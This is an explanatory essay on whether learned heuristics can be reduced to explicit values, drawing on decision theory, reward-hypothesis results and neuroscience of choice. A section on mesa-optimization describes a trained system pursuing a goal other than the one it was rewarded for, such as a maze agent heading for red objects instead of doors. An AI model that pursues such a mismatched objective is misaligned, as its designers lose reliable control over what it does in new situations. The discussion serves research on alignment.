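# Can learned heuristics be reduced to explicitly specified values?

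## What does it mean to reduce a learned heuristic to a value?

A heuristic is a rule that links a cue to an action and works in the situations where an agent learned it or where natural selection favoured it. An agent that follows a heuristic does not compute the consequences of its actions. A plant follows one when it grows towards the light, and so does a cook who takes the pan off the stove when the butter turns brown, without considering what would happen otherwise. Much animal behaviour comes from such rules, and perhaps so does the behaviour of computer programs that have learned from experience or from text. Economists, neuroscientists and artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether a statement of what the agent values could replace such a collection of rules.

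Reducing a learned heuristic to a value means showing that the behaviour it produces is, at least approximately, the pursuit of something a person could write down. Much of the interest in doing this is practical, because a designer who knows what a machine values can work out how it will act in situations nobody has tried. With only a list of the machine's rules, the designer would have to guess how it will act in any situation the list doesn't cover.

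A hypothetical forager repeatedly chooses between a red bush and a green bush, and picks red nine times in ten. In its home valley, the red bush is always the sweet one. The descriptions "seeks sugar", "seeks red" and "follows the rule 'pick red'" fit its record equally well, each with the same allowance for the one pick in ten that goes to green. Watching the forager for longer in the valley won't show which description is right, because it never encounters a sweet green bush or a red one that isn't sweet.

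Suppose the forager moves to a new valley where exactly one of the two bushes is sweet on each occasion, the red one as often as the green, so colour doesn't predict sweetness. The forager can smell which bush is sweet. A forager that seeks sugar will choose by smell and, if it slips as often as before, still get a sweet berry nine times in ten. A forager that seeks red, or that follows the rule, will keep picking red and get a sweet berry only half the time. Machine-learning researchers call such a move a distribution shift, meaning that the situations an agent now meets differ from those that shaped it.

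Behaviour in the new valley does not distinguish the value "seeks red" from the rule "pick red". Another change, such as putting a fence in front of the red bush, would be needed. A forager that seeks red things has a reason to walk round the fence, while the rule applies only to two bushes within reach. The test for sugar is also imperfect, because a value predicts behaviour only together with beliefs about the world. Without the smell, a sugar-seeker that still believed red bushes were sweet would pick red at first and shift away from it only as it found more sour berries.

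### Policies, rewards and two meanings of "value"

Several terms in this subject come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward (the standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A *policy* maps situations to actions, or to probabilities of actions. It can be as simple as a lookup table or can involve a long search. The forager's policy for the home valley has one line: red with probability 0.9, green with probability 0.1. An agent may have thousands of heuristics, but it has one policy, which includes whatever it does where none of its heuristics apply. An *inherited rule* is a heuristic that is fixed by the agent's genes, or their counterpart in a simulation, and not acquired during its life.

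*Reward* is the number that a learning process receives after an action and uses to change the policy. If a sweet berry brings a reward of 1 and a sour one 0, a process that raises the probability of well-rewarded actions will make the forager more likely to choose red berries in the home valley.

A *value function* is a learned estimate of the future reward to expect from a given situation. Sutton and Barto point out that a situation can bring little immediate reward and still have a high value, because better situations regularly follow it. At home, the forager can expect nine sweet berries from its next ten choices, so a correct value function gives 9. In the new valley, the correct value is 5 if the forager keeps picking red. If the forager's estimate is still 9 on arrival, it is wrong, and anyone can show this by counting berries.

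A value function forecasts the future reward from a situation, but a value in the ethical sense is not a forecast. If someone who values honesty moves to a town full of liars, that value does not become false. What an agent treats as better or worse may stay fixed while all its forecasts change. An agent can also do without a value function. Some training methods imitate natural selection by trying out many fixed policies, keeping the ones that collect the most reward, varying those at random and repeating. The resulting policy may be very skilful even though nothing in the process estimated future reward from a situation.

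A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers options with a higher expected number, meaning the probability-weighted average. If a sweet berry has utility 1 and a sour one 0, picking from a bush whose berries are sweet with probability 0.7 has an expected utility of 0.7, and the forager prefers it to picking from a bush where that probability is 0.6. A utility function summarises preferences the agent already has, whereas reward changes the agent's policy. The two can differ, since a process that rewards sugar may produce a forager whose choices fit a utility function that assigns higher numbers to redder berries.

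An *explicit value specification* is a statement, separate from the behaviour, of what counts as better. It can be a reward function (a formula that fixes the reward for every situation and action), a utility function or a set of written principles. The separation matters because a record of everything the forager has done does not become a value specification when we relabel it as everything the forager wanted to do.

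### Three strengths of reduction

A claim that behaviour reduces to values can be weak or strong. In a *descriptive reduction*, the agent behaves as if it were maximising a stated utility or reward. A *predictive reduction* requires that the stated values predict behaviour in new situations better than a list of the observed rules. In a *mechanistic reduction*, something inside the agent represents the stated values and drives its choices.

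"Seeks sugar" is a descriptive reduction of the forager if it fits what the forager does in the home valley. Whether it is also a predictive reduction depends on what the forager does after the move. A mechanistic reduction would also require something like a group of neurons whose activity tracks the expected sweetness of a bush and whose disturbance changes which bush the forager picks.

Economists draw a version of this contrast between the weakest and strongest claims. Robson and Samuelson (2026), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences*, distinguish several notions of utility, which Robson and Robalino (2025) summarised ahead of the book in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. *Representational utility*, the standard notion in economics, is a device for describing choices and has no existence of its own. *Substantive utility* is brain activity that drives choice. (Robson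 and Samuelson more tentatively add *hedonic utility*, which is substantive utility that can also be interpreted as pleasure.) Representational utility corresponds to descriptive reduction, and substantive utility to mechanistic reduction in an agent with a brain. The classification has no separate category for predictive reduction, which is often what a designer most wants.

Robson and Robalino defend the substantive notion. They offer an evolutionary argument for why individuals would have utility functions, but their main evidence is an experiment on two monkeys by Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*. The experimenters offered the monkeys choices between gambles for juice and certain amounts of juice. They worked out each monkey's utility function, which was S-shaped, from the certain amount it treated as equal to each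 gamble. Up to this point, the function only describes the monkey's choices. The experimenters then tested it on choices involving new gambles, and it predicted those too. They also recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation and learning, and found that the bursts of firing after unexpected juice rose and fell with the utility function.

One experiment thus bears on all three strengths, though least securely on the mechanistic one. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz recorded their 83 dopamine neurons in a task without any choice, where the animal saw a cue for one of three gambles and waited for the outcome. This design was reasonable, because it is unclear what an animal is predicting when it faces two offers. But activity that matches utility when the animal isn't choosing does not show that the activity drives choice. Robson and Robalino describe dopamine's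 exact role as controversial. Some researchers think it teaches the brain which cues lead to reward, and others think it reflects wanting.

There is also a mathematical reason for caution. In *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice can mimic predictions of utility-stage models*, Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) constructed a heuristic that makes exactly the same choices as a maximiser of expected value but never computes the value of an option. For example, suppose one gamble offers a 60% chance of 10 drops of juice and another offers a 40% chance of 12 drops. A maximiser multiplies probability by amount, gets 6 and 4.8, and takes the first gamble. The heuristic compares how much each attribute differs between the gambles, relative to its average. The probabilities differ by 0.2 around an average of 0.5, which is 40%. The amounts differ by 2 around an average of 11, which is about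 18%. Probability differs more, so the heuristic uses probability alone and also takes the first gamble.

The agreement is no accident of the numbers. Write *P* for the average probability and *R* for the average amount, so that one gamble offers *P* + *p* and *R* + *r*, and the other *P* − *p* and *R* − *r*. A maximiser takes the first gamble when

(*P* + *p*)(*R* + *r*) > (*P* − *p*)(*R* − *r*).

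Multiplying out and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves *pR* + *rP* > 0, or

*p*/*P* > −*r*/*R*.

When one gamble has better odds and the other a bigger prize, this inequality compares the relative difference in odds with the relative difference in prize, and the larger difference decides the choice. When one gamble is better in both respects, the heuristic picks it whichever attribute it looks at. The two procedures therefore agree on every such pair, and an observer with an unlimited record of choices could not tell which one the agent was using.

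The proof covers only choices between two options, and it requires a utility that can be separated into contributions from each attribute. Many standard models of risk and delay meet that condition. Within the proof's scope, expected value predicts the agent's choice for any new pair of gambles even if nothing in the agent computes expected value, so predictive reduction can succeed completely when mechanistic reduction fails.

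Evidence about mechanism therefore has to come from inside the agent. Padoa-Schioppa (2015), in a commentary on *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, replied that neurons in two regions at the front of the brain encode the subjective value of goods offered and chosen, and that damage to these regions selectively disrupts economic decisions. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) adds that electrical stimulation has causally linked one of the regions, the orbitofrontal cortex, to what an animal chooses. Lesions and stimulation are better evidence than recordings because they intervene, but they show most directly that the region matters to the choice, which leaves open what it computes. Hayden (2025), in *Compare first, evaluate later*, discusses an experiment by Perkins and Rich which suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex compares options before it evaluates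 them, the reverse of the usual account. There is serious evidence for substantive utility in primates, but the order and nature of the steps remain in dispute.

Value might also explain why an agent uses a heuristic without being part of the heuristic itself. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, separates formal value, which summarises a pattern of preferences, from mechanistic value, which an agent represents and uses. He considers elimination by aspects, a heuristic in which a person picks the most important feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats with the next feature until one option is left. Sripada grants that someone following this procedure never computes an overall value for any option, but argues that people learn which heuristic to use for each kind of problem by tracking how well each has done in accuracy, time and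 effort. If he is right, people use value to choose a heuristic but not to carry it out. Some human heuristics would then be reducible to value at the level of choosing between them, but this argument doesn't apply to an agent that has a single rule and never chose it.

### The objective that shaped the agent and the values of the agent that resulted

Reducing a heuristic to a value can mean reducing it to the objective that shaped the agent, such as the reward in training or reproductive success in evolution, or to whatever set of values best describes the resulting agent. The second kind of reduction may be possible even when the first is not.

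*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) uses a bottle cap to distinguish a system's intended purpose from any goal it pursues itself. A person designed the cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap pursues nothing. In machine learning, the *base objective* is the criterion used in training, and the *behavioural objective* is what the trained system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour. If the system searches through possible actions or plans and scores them, the criterion it actually uses is its *mesa-objective*. The base objective is the target that shapes the system, while the other two belong to the resulting agent. A reduction to the behavioural objective describes what the agent does, and a reduction to the mesa-objective is a claim about the mechanism that produces that behaviour.

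Their illustration resembles the forager. A program learns to find its way through mazes and gets a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so a reward for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores. In mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained program may go to the doors, which still serves the base objective, or it may just as well go to the red objects, with no loss of skill. In the second case, the program has a value that can be stated in a few words but differs from the one its designers rewarded.

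Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an example. To a first approximation, natural selection favors organisms with higher *fitness*, or expected reproductive success. Plants serve that objective through heuristics, without trying to achieve anything. Humans do have goals, but few people care how common their genes become, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny, but it is enough to show that a selection process can produce agents whose goals differ from what it selects for.

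The same separation clears up an argument about learning methods that adjust a policy directly. In a *policy gradient* method, the program acts, adds up the reward that follows, and raises or lowers the probability of each action accordingly. In rock, paper, scissors, it can learn to play each move a third of the time. Sripada reports that Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have argued that such an agent acts without calculating value, because nobody can work out the value of a move from those probabilities. Sripada answers that the method used value throughout training, in the reward totals that drove each adjustment, and that the finished policy reflects it. They can both be right, because Sripada is describing the objective that shaped the policy and Hayden and Niv are describing what the agent has to work with when it acts. A forager trained this way would store a probability for each bush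 and would not need any internal representation of sugar.

How far trained agents usually depart from the objective that shaped them is an open question. According to shard theory, reinforcement learning leaves an agent with many drives tied to particular situations, not a copy of the reward. But once training has stopped, as Hubinger and colleagues note, the system's output no longer depends on the base objective. Sugar may explain why the forager came to pick red at home, but it will help predict what the forager does in the new valley only if something in the forager still responds to sugar.

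## Can every pattern of behaviour be described as maximising something?

Any deterministic policy can be described as maximising a reward. Such a policy prescribes a single action for each *history*, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. We can define a reward that is 1 when the agent takes the prescribed action and 0 when it does anything else. An agent that follows the policy then gets the highest possible reward at every step, so it behaves exactly as if it were maximising this reward.

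Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, used this construction to rebut an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, people could not notice any inconsistency in the choices of a machine much cleverer than they are, so they should model it as an expected utility maximiser, and such maximisers are dangerous. Shah replied that every agent fits that model, and that the familiar dangers come from agents that pursue goals or explicitly maximise a reward. A wind-up car that keeps spinning its wheels against a wall maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to doing so, but nobody would conclude that the car is trying to achieve something.

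The construction is uninformative because writing it down requires already knowing what the car does after each history. The resulting reward function restates the policy in a different notation, so it can't be used to predict what the car will do after a history nobody has observed. It also doesn't summarise the policy, because it needs an entry for every history. With two possible actions at each step and nothing else to record, there are more than a million histories of 20 steps.

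Even this trivial result depends on how the reward is defined. Suppose a moth's policy is to approach a flame for two steps and fly into it on the third, and it earns one unit of reward for each step that follows the policy. If it follows the policy throughout, it collects 3 units and dies. If it swerves on the third step, it loses one unit but can collect two more on its next approach, and it can repeat this indefinitely, so following the policy no longer earns the most. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, had used a version without this flaw. It rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its whole history belongs to a chosen set, so a moth that has swerved once gets nothing afterwards. They wanted to show that a reward function for safe behaviour exists whenever safe behaviour is possible, but noted that this doesn't settle whether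 a machine could learn such a function from a reasonable amount of data.

Policies that involve chance are harder to describe as maximisation. The forager picks red nine times in ten. If red had a higher expected reward than green, always picking red would do better. If the two had the same expected reward, every mixture of red and green would do equally well. A reward for each pick can therefore make the forager's policy one of many best policies, but never the only best one. Anyone who describes the forager as a maximiser has to treat the green picks as mistakes or the two bushes as equally rewarding.

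### Limiting what the utility may depend on

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts the argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between consistent choices and goals. Such a connection may lie in what utility is allowed to depend on. *A simple toy coherence theorem* assumes that every action has a fixed consequence and that only the final state of the world has value.

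Some behaviour doesn't fit this restriction. Suppose the forager reaches a fork each evening by either the river path or the hill path, and can go on to a red bush or a green one. It sleeps at the red bush if it came by the river and at the green bush if it came by the hill. If only the final place counts, the first habit implies that red is at least as good as green, and the second that green is at least as good as red, so the two must be equally good. But if the forager likes berries and would still give one up to keep to its habit, no utility over final states (the bush it sleeps at and the berries it has left) fits its behaviour. A utility that also depends on the path the forager took can fit it.

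A utility function that gives every outcome the same value also fits every policy, because no outcome is better than any other. To rule out any behaviour, a utility function must therefore give at least one available alternative a strictly lower value than what the agent does.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known restriction on preferences comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out in the 1940s when an agent's preferences can be represented by an expected utility. Their theorem sets four conditions, or axioms, on how the agent compares lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

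*Completeness* means that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. If an agent is indifferent between two options, a small improvement to either one makes the agent prefer it, which need not happen if the agent has no view. *Transitivity* means that an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C.

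*Independence* requires that if the forager prefers a sweet berry to a bland one, it also prefers "heads a sweet berry, tails a sour one" to "heads a bland berry, tails a sour one", however the coin is weighted. The outcome on tails is the same in both gambles, so it should make no difference. *Continuity* requires that if the forager likes sweet berries best and sour ones least, there is some probability at which it is indifferent between a bland berry for certain and a gamble between a sweet berry and a sour one.

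The theorem is that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all lotteries as the agent does. The break-even points determine the utilities. If a sweet berry has utility 1 and a sour one 0, and the forager treats a bland berry as equal to a 40% chance of a sweet berry and a 60% chance of a sour one, then the bland berry has utility 0.4. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz used much the same method on their monkeys, with amounts of juice. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the rest of the function is fixed.

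How much the theorem excludes depends on what counts as an outcome. Shah points out that most of the axioms concern probabilities, so in a world without chance only transitivity is left. If outcomes are whole histories, an observer can't observe an agent violating even that. Suppose the forager takes a strawberry over a raspberry on Monday, a raspberry over a blackberry on Tuesday and a blackberry over a strawberry on Wednesday. Monday's strawberry and Wednesday's belong to different histories, so an observer can call these choices a cycle only after deciding that the day makes no difference.

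The theorem does not cover agents that break the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no theorem shows such agents must follow strategies worse than others available to them.

### From preferences over histories to a reward for each step

In reinforcement learning, the corresponding claim is the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) looked for the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over finite histories, and count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the agent weakly prefers the histories the first policy produces to those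 the second produces.

The four axioms alone are enough for the hypothesis to hold in a weak sense. The theorem assigns a utility to each history, and the reward for a step can be the change in utility that the step produces. If a history has utility 5 before the forager eats a berry and 7 afterwards, eating the berry brings a reward of 2. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But the reward for each step may depend on everything that came before it, so computing it requires a complete memory.

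Researchers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the interest in rewards has had less to do with what they can express than with how easily a computer can work with them. With a Markov reward, a program can compute the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, without treating every possible past as a separate case.

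Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires one more axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Let *A* and *B* be two possible futures, *t* a single step, and *t*·*A* the history in which *t* comes first and *A* follows. In terms of utility, the axiom is

*u*(*t*·*A*) − *u*(*t*·*B*) = *γ*(*t*) × [*u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*)],

where *γ*(*t*) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the step but not on the futures. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse their order, and it must shrink every such difference in the same proportion.

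The axiom can also be stated without utilities, as indifference between two gambles. When *γ*(*t*) is 1, the gambles are coin flips. Suppose the forager faces an equal chance of a good day and a bad day, and a boring walk will come before one of them. The axiom requires the forager not to care which day the walk would delay, because its chances of the walk and of the good day are the same either way.

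The formula for reward follows quickly. Let *B* be the empty history, in which nothing further happens, and give it utility 0. The equation becomes

*u*(*t*·*A*) = *u*(*t*) + *γ*(*t*) × *u*(*A*).

The first term, *u*(*t*), depends only on the step, so it can serve as the reward for that step. The discount factor, *γ*(*t*), multiplies the value of everything later. For three steps with a reward of 1 each, and discount factors of 0.9 on the first step and 0.5 on the second, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.35.

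The textbook discount is a constant, such as 0.9. Here it may vary from step to step, and the preferences determine it. A discount of 1 at every step means that rewards are simply added up, and a discount of 0 at some step means that later rewards don't count, as at the end of a game. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms are necessary as well as sufficient, and give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward and the discount from preferences that satisfy them.

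A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose the forager has no initial preference between strawberries and raspberries but always wants whichever it didn't eat last. By the equation, two futures that are equally good at the start must remain equally good after any first step, but this forager prefers raspberries once it has eaten a strawberry. If its situation includes the last berry it ate, a reward of 1 for each change of berry describes its preferences exactly. The agent itself needn't remember that berry, because Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to rewards computed from the observations of a designer, who may see more than the agent does.

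Psychologists have shown in many experiments that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuit of it, and that their theorem assumes only that the goal can be stated rationally. This is a fair defence of the reward hypothesis, but it limits what the theorem can show about heuristics. The theorem starts from a preference between every pair of lotteries over histories. If an agent follows rules, an observer sees only its actions and has to infer those preferences from them, and different preferences can lead to the same actions.

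### What a Markov reward cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered a designer who knows what she wants from a learner and must convey it through a Markov reward. She may have in mind a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of courses of events. They proved that each of these three kinds of task includes cases no Markov reward can express.

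The simplest interesting case has two states. A guard walks back and forth between a front room and a back room. Each room has a left door and a right door, and both lead to the other room. Alice wants the guard to use a different side in each room, either left in front and right in back or right in front and left in back. She wants both of these policies to be optimal and the other two to be suboptimal.

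If "left in front, right in back" is optimal, then left is a best action in the front room and right is a best action in the back room. If "right in front, left in back" is optimal too, then both doors are best actions in both rooms. A guard who always goes left or always goes right therefore chooses a best action every time, so the two policies Alice wanted to exclude are also optimal.

Alice might ask for less and require only that each acceptable policy beat each unacceptable one. This fails as well. Write *f*ₗ and *f*ᵣ for the rewards of the left and right doors in the front room, *b*ₗ and *b*ᵣ for those in the back room, and *γ* for a constant discount. The rewards from one round trip are:

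| Policy | Reward per round trip |
|---|---|
| Left in front, right in back (wanted) | *f*ₗ + *γb*ᵣ |
| Right in front, left in back (wanted) | *f*ᵣ + *γb*ₗ |
| Left in both | *f*ₗ + *γb*ₗ |
| Right in both | *f*ᵣ + *γb*ᵣ |

The two wanted policies add up to the same total as the two unwanted ones, so they can't both be better than both of the others. If Alice also accepted "left in both", the weaker demand would be easy to meet, because a reward of 1 for each left door and 0 for each right door ranks "right in both" last. According to Bowling and colleagues, her original task violates the fifth axiom because what she wants in one room depends on what the guard did in the other. Recording the last door in the state solves this, just as recording the last berry did for the forager.

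A less troubling failure involves a state the agent never enters. Suppose the guard always stays in the front room, and Alice accepts only policies that would have him turn right in the back room. Rewarding that turn can't raise the value of those policies as measured from the front room, the measure Abel and colleagues use, because the guard never collects the reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such demands by ranking policies only by the histories they produce. This loses nothing from a description of what the agent does, and the unused part of the policy matters only if someone moves the guard to the back room.

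These limits don't affect every policy. If a deterministic policy depends only on the current state, a Markov reward of 1 for its action in each state and 0 for any other action makes it optimal, provided that no action can shorten or prolong the agent's life. This is the trivial construction again, with states in place of histories. A simple heuristic such as "pick red" can therefore be described as maximising a Markov reward. The limits matter when a rule depends on something the state leaves out, or when the description has to rank several policies rather than pick out one.

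Abel and colleagues also tested how common the failures are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly for small environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every condition, this was impossible for some of the sets, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. The check is efficient, and a computer can complete it if the environment is small enough. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

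Another of their results bears on distribution shift. A task may be expressible as a reward function in each of several environments, even though no single reward function works in all of them. For example, a forager might always turn left at a fork, while the reward can depend only on the place it reaches. At home, the left path leads to the pond and the right path to the meadow, so the reward must be higher for the pond. In another valley the paths are reversed, so the reward must be higher for the meadow. No single reward function of this kind fits both valleys, though the rule "turn left" describes the forager's behaviour in both.

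### Risk, several aims and more than one number

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examined when a single Markov reward can express three classes of task: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does (for example, always being able to return to its starting point). They found that most tasks in each class cannot be expressed this way.

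An agent's preferences about risk can violate independence. Suppose an agent scores each lottery by its average minus three times its variance, a standard measure of spread. It prefers two drops of juice for certain to one drop for certain, since the scores are 2 and 1. Now make each prize depend on a fair coin, with nothing on tails. The gamble for two drops has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so its score is −2. The gamble for one drop has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its score is −0.25. The agent now prefers the gamble for the smaller prize, which reverses its earlier preference even though both prizes were made uncertain in the same way.

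Bowling and colleagues discuss a related case in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 to add to it. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent's best policy is to choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first result to the state. This recovers the best policy in their example, but it doesn't make the agent's whole ranking of lotteries an expected-utility ranking, because the reversal in the juice example remains however much the agent remembers.

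A limit on one aim can have the same effect. Suppose a driverless taxi should earn as much as possible, provided that its battery doesn't lose charge on average over a shift. Plan A earns 2 and leaves the charge unchanged. Plan B earns 10 but uses one unit of charge, so the taxi must prefer A. Plan C earns nothing and gains one unit. A coin flip between B and C earns 5 on average and breaks even on charge, while a coin flip between A and C earns only 1. Mixing A and B each with C reverses the preference, so again a single expected utility can't represent the taxi's aim, even though the aim is clear.

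Some researchers have responded by using more than one number. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on a result by Melvin Hausner from the 1950s. Without continuity, the other axioms yield a list of utilities that the agent compares as a dictionary orders words, so the second number matters only when the first is tied. An agent has preferences of this kind if it puts safety before food and would not accept any extra danger for any amount of food. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition under which preferences need two such numbers. They find that the best policies then keep many of the convenient properties of the one-number case, unlike policies for problems that set a limit on one aim, such as the taxi's.

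Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several dimensions that characterises it. The guard's task, for instance, becomes easy to specify with one score that counts left doors, another that counts right doors, and a required minimum of one on each per round trip. But because such a reward exists for every set of policies, its existence again provides no information about the agent.

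### Conditions for a descriptive reduction

Fixing which outcomes count as the same rules out the trivial construction. The conditions below then limit which behaviour a single utility or reward can describe. The first five apply to any expected utility, the sixth to a Markov reward, and the last to a reward that depends only on results.

| Condition | A heuristic that breaks it | How the break shows |
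|---|---|---|
| The agent randomises only between equally good options | Pick red nine times in ten | No reward per pick makes this mixture better than all others |
| Completeness | Keep what you have unless the offer is better in every respect | It won't swap a small sweet berry for a large bland one, or the reverse, even if the offered berry is slightly improved |
| Transitivity | Take the sweeter berry if the difference is at least 2 points, otherwise the larger one | With sweetness 1, 2 and 3 and sizes 3, 2 and 1, it prefers the first berry to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first |
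| Independence | Take a sure thing if there is one, otherwise the gamble with the highest average | It takes 5 drops for certain over an 80% chance of 10, but a 40% chance of 10 over a 50% chance of 5 |
| Continuity | Never cross open ground if there is any chance of a hawk | No chance of a hawk is small enough for a larger meal to make up for it |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Never pick from the same bush twice running | The better bush depends on the last one visited |
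| Only results count | Turn left at the fork | It keeps turning left when the two paths exchange destinations |

The remedies differ in how much they change the description. The rule against repeating a bush only needs the state to include the last bush, while the hawk rule needs a second number that takes priority over the first. The sure-thing rule is harder to accommodate because no utility function over amounts of juice has an expected value that ranks both pairs of gambles as the rule does.

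## When does a value description do more than restate the behaviour?

A description of an agent's values does more than restate its behaviour when it predicts something the record of that behaviour leaves open, or predicts the same things from much less information. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a person, an animal or a machine as long as doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this approach the *intentional stance*. An observer who takes it treats the system as a rational agent and expects it to do what such an agent would do, given its beliefs and desires. Dennett contrasted this with the *physical stance*, which predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics.

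In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare how much explanation goal-based and mechanical descriptions need for three of Dennett's examples. If we say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a high level even when the network is used without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. A value can therefore be the better predictor even for a system that only reacts.

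### Testing goals against rules

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by a goal it pursues. The observer starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. She then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be for a device, averaged over all the devices she considers possible, and how probable it would be for an agent, averaged over possible goals and error rates. If these averages are *D* and *G*, Bayes' rule gives

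P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

The averaging puts flexible hypotheses at a disadvantage. A large table of rules can fit almost any behaviour once someone has filled it in, but before that it assigns only a small probability to each thing the system might do.

Suppose the forager makes ten picks at home, nine of them red. The device hypothesis needs a table with one entry, the probability of picking red, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Averaged over those values, the probability of this exact sequence of picks is 1/110. The agent hypothesis needs a goal, such as sugar, and an error rate that is also equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the average is again 1/110. The observer therefore still gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, as she did at the start, and would do so even after ten thousand such picks.

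Now the forager meets ten different pairs of bushes, once each, and takes the sweet berry every time. A table of rules needs a separate entry for each pair, and no entry helps predict another, so each pick has probability 1/2 and the whole record 1/1024. Describing the forager as a sugar-seeker covers all ten pairs with one goal and one error rate, and gives the record probability 1/11. Even if sugar is only one of four goals the observer considers, *G* is at least 1/44, and the probability that she is watching an agent rises above 95%.

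Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle they steered around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Devices reacted to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. This gives 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, and so more than 10¹⁴ deterministic tables. Agents took the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from errors. The device hypothesis fitted better by a factor of more than 100 million when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent hypothesis fitted better by a factor of about 900 when it went straight to a balloon. The agent hypothesis also fitted much better when the triangle took 66 steps to a balloon it could have reached in 36, because the route was hard to find by accident.

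The result depends on which agents the observer considers. In one run, the triangle set out for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis fitted this better than an agent with a fixed goal, but an agent that could occasionally change its goal fitted far better than either. In another run, the triangle followed the walls, and the test favoured the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues grant that one might say the triangle wanted to avoid walls, but this was not among the four goals they allowed, so the test compared a rule about walls only with a desire for balloons.

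The test also depends on how the observer weights programs. In an idealised version, she considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. A device program can then contain a general procedure for simulating agents, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that procedure to the description. Penalising programs for computing time reduces this problem, but if the penalty applies to devices' planning and not to agents', everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is a subjective probability, which varies with what the observer knows and how much she can compute.

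### Scoring a single goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett but ask how well one stated utility function predicts a policy. A utility function alone makes poor predictions about an agent that errs, so they add a model of error. For each level of average utility that the agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. This keeps the assumptions about the agent to a minimum. For a single choice, the resulting policy picks each action with a probability proportional to

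exp(*β* × expected utility of the action).

The number *β* measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When *β* is 0, the agent picks at random, and as *β* grows, the agent comes closer to always picking the better option. A negative *β* describes an agent that tends to pick the worse option.

The next step is to find the *β* that best predicts what the agent actually does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the agent's actual choice, minus the same average for uniform guessing. With *n* possible actions,

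score = max over *β* of the average of [ln P_β(action taken) − ln(1/*n*)].

MacDermott and colleagues call this *maximum entropy goal-directedness* and measure it in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

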